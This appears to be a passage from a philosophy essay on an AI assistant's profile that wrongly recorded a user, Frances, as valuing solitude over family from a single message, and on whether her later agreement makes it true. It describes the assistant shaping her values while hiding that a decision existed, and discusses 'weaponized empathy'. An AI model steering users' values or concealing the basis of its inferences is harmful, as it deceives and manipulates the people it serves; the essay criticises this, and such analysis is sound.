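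Dividing a profile's agreement with a user by the user's agreement with herself can give a misleading score. Suppose Frances is equally likely to choose her family or solitude whenever someone asks. Two of her answers will agree half the time, and a profile that contains either choice will also agree with her half the time. The ratio is then 1, which looks perfect even though the profile has recorded nothing about her. Researchers who use this baseline should report how consistent people were along with the ratio.

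If Frances reads the line while she is undecided, she may believe it and stop wondering. The line would then have been a good prediction of what she would value after reading it, because reading it helped bring that about. It would still have been a false report of what she valued on that Friday, and she might have accepted the opposite line just as readily.

### If she now agrees with the line

In a more troubling case, Frances did put her family first, and the line was false. A month later she comes across it in her profile, thinks it explains a good deal about the past few years, and begins to live by it with her assistant's help. Two years later, she spends most weekends alone and sees her family at Christmas. She sincerely says that solitude matters more to her than her family does, and she would think less of herself if she went back to having lunch with people out of guilt.

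There is a good argument that the line is no longer an error. It gives Frances's ranking correctly and passes every test of what she values now, including her answers from month to month, what she does with her weekends and what she would reproach herself for. The ranking began with a machine's mistake, but people also acquire values from their parents, from novels and from chance remarks, and nobody calls their descriptions of themselves inaccurate for that reason. Anyone who insists the line is still false has to say that Frances still really holds her old ranking. If she shows no sign of it, we have no reason to believe that. And if accepting a self-interpretation can help to make a value what it is, that should hold even when the interpretation began as somebody else's mistake.

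This seems right about what Frances values now, but her present agreement can't make the line true of the week when her mother fell. Similarly, if a university clerk enrols a physics applicant in chemistry and she comes to love it, the register describes her correctly two years later, but it was still wrong on the day the clerk filled it in. The old error matters if Frances relies on the line to understand her past. If she tells her son that she never cared much for family life, she will be mistaken about herself, as Nora was when she said she had never cared for her friends, and the mistake may hurt him.

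The student at least knew which subject she had applied for. Frances thought her assistant had drawn the line from hundreds of conversations, when it was based on one message. She believed she was finding out what she already valued, so she had no reason to ask whether solitude deserved to come before her family. By the time she did ask, she may have been looking for reasons to support an answer she believed was already hers. The assistant had influenced a decision that was hers to make and had hidden from her that there was a decision. That wrong to Frances would remain even if the line were now accurate in every detail.

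Yun and colleagues worry about "weaponized empathy", the deliberate use of a system's apparent understanding of people to steer them. A careless company could have much the same effect on Frances without intending to.

If a friend had remarked that Frances had always been a bit of a hermit, that might have changed her life just as much. But Frances would have known roughly what her friend was basing the remark on, and could have asked her what she meant. Yun and colleagues argue that people can usually judge one another's motives, whereas a chatbot's objectives are hidden from its users and it risks nothing if it misleads them. This slightly overstates the difference, because people often misjudge each other's motives and companies do risk their reputations. Still, Frances had fewer ways to question the line than she would have had with a friend's remark.

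Telling her about the mistake is one way to find out how much her agreement depends on it. Someone could show her the Friday message, the line that came from it, and a list of the invitations the assistant helped her refuse. If she is horrified and rings her sister, she had agreed largely because she misunderstood where the line came from. If she thinks it over and still puts solitude first, perhaps because she has started painting again and knows she couldn't do it with a full house, she has a reason that doesn't depend on the mistake. She may even be glad it happened. The company should still have told her two years earlier, when she could have considered the question with her family life intact.

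Her answer needs some caution because the line has helped to change her. She has had two years to get used to her own company, and her sister may not want her back. In the Lund experiments, some people who corrected an altered answer still moved towards it afterwards, so learning of a mistake may not undo all its effects. If many users were in her position, a company could tell half of them immediately how such a line had got into their profiles, and the other half some months later. Before telling the second group, it could compare how many in each group still agreed with the line. If far fewer of those who knew still agreed, that would suggest many in the other group agreed only because they didn't know.
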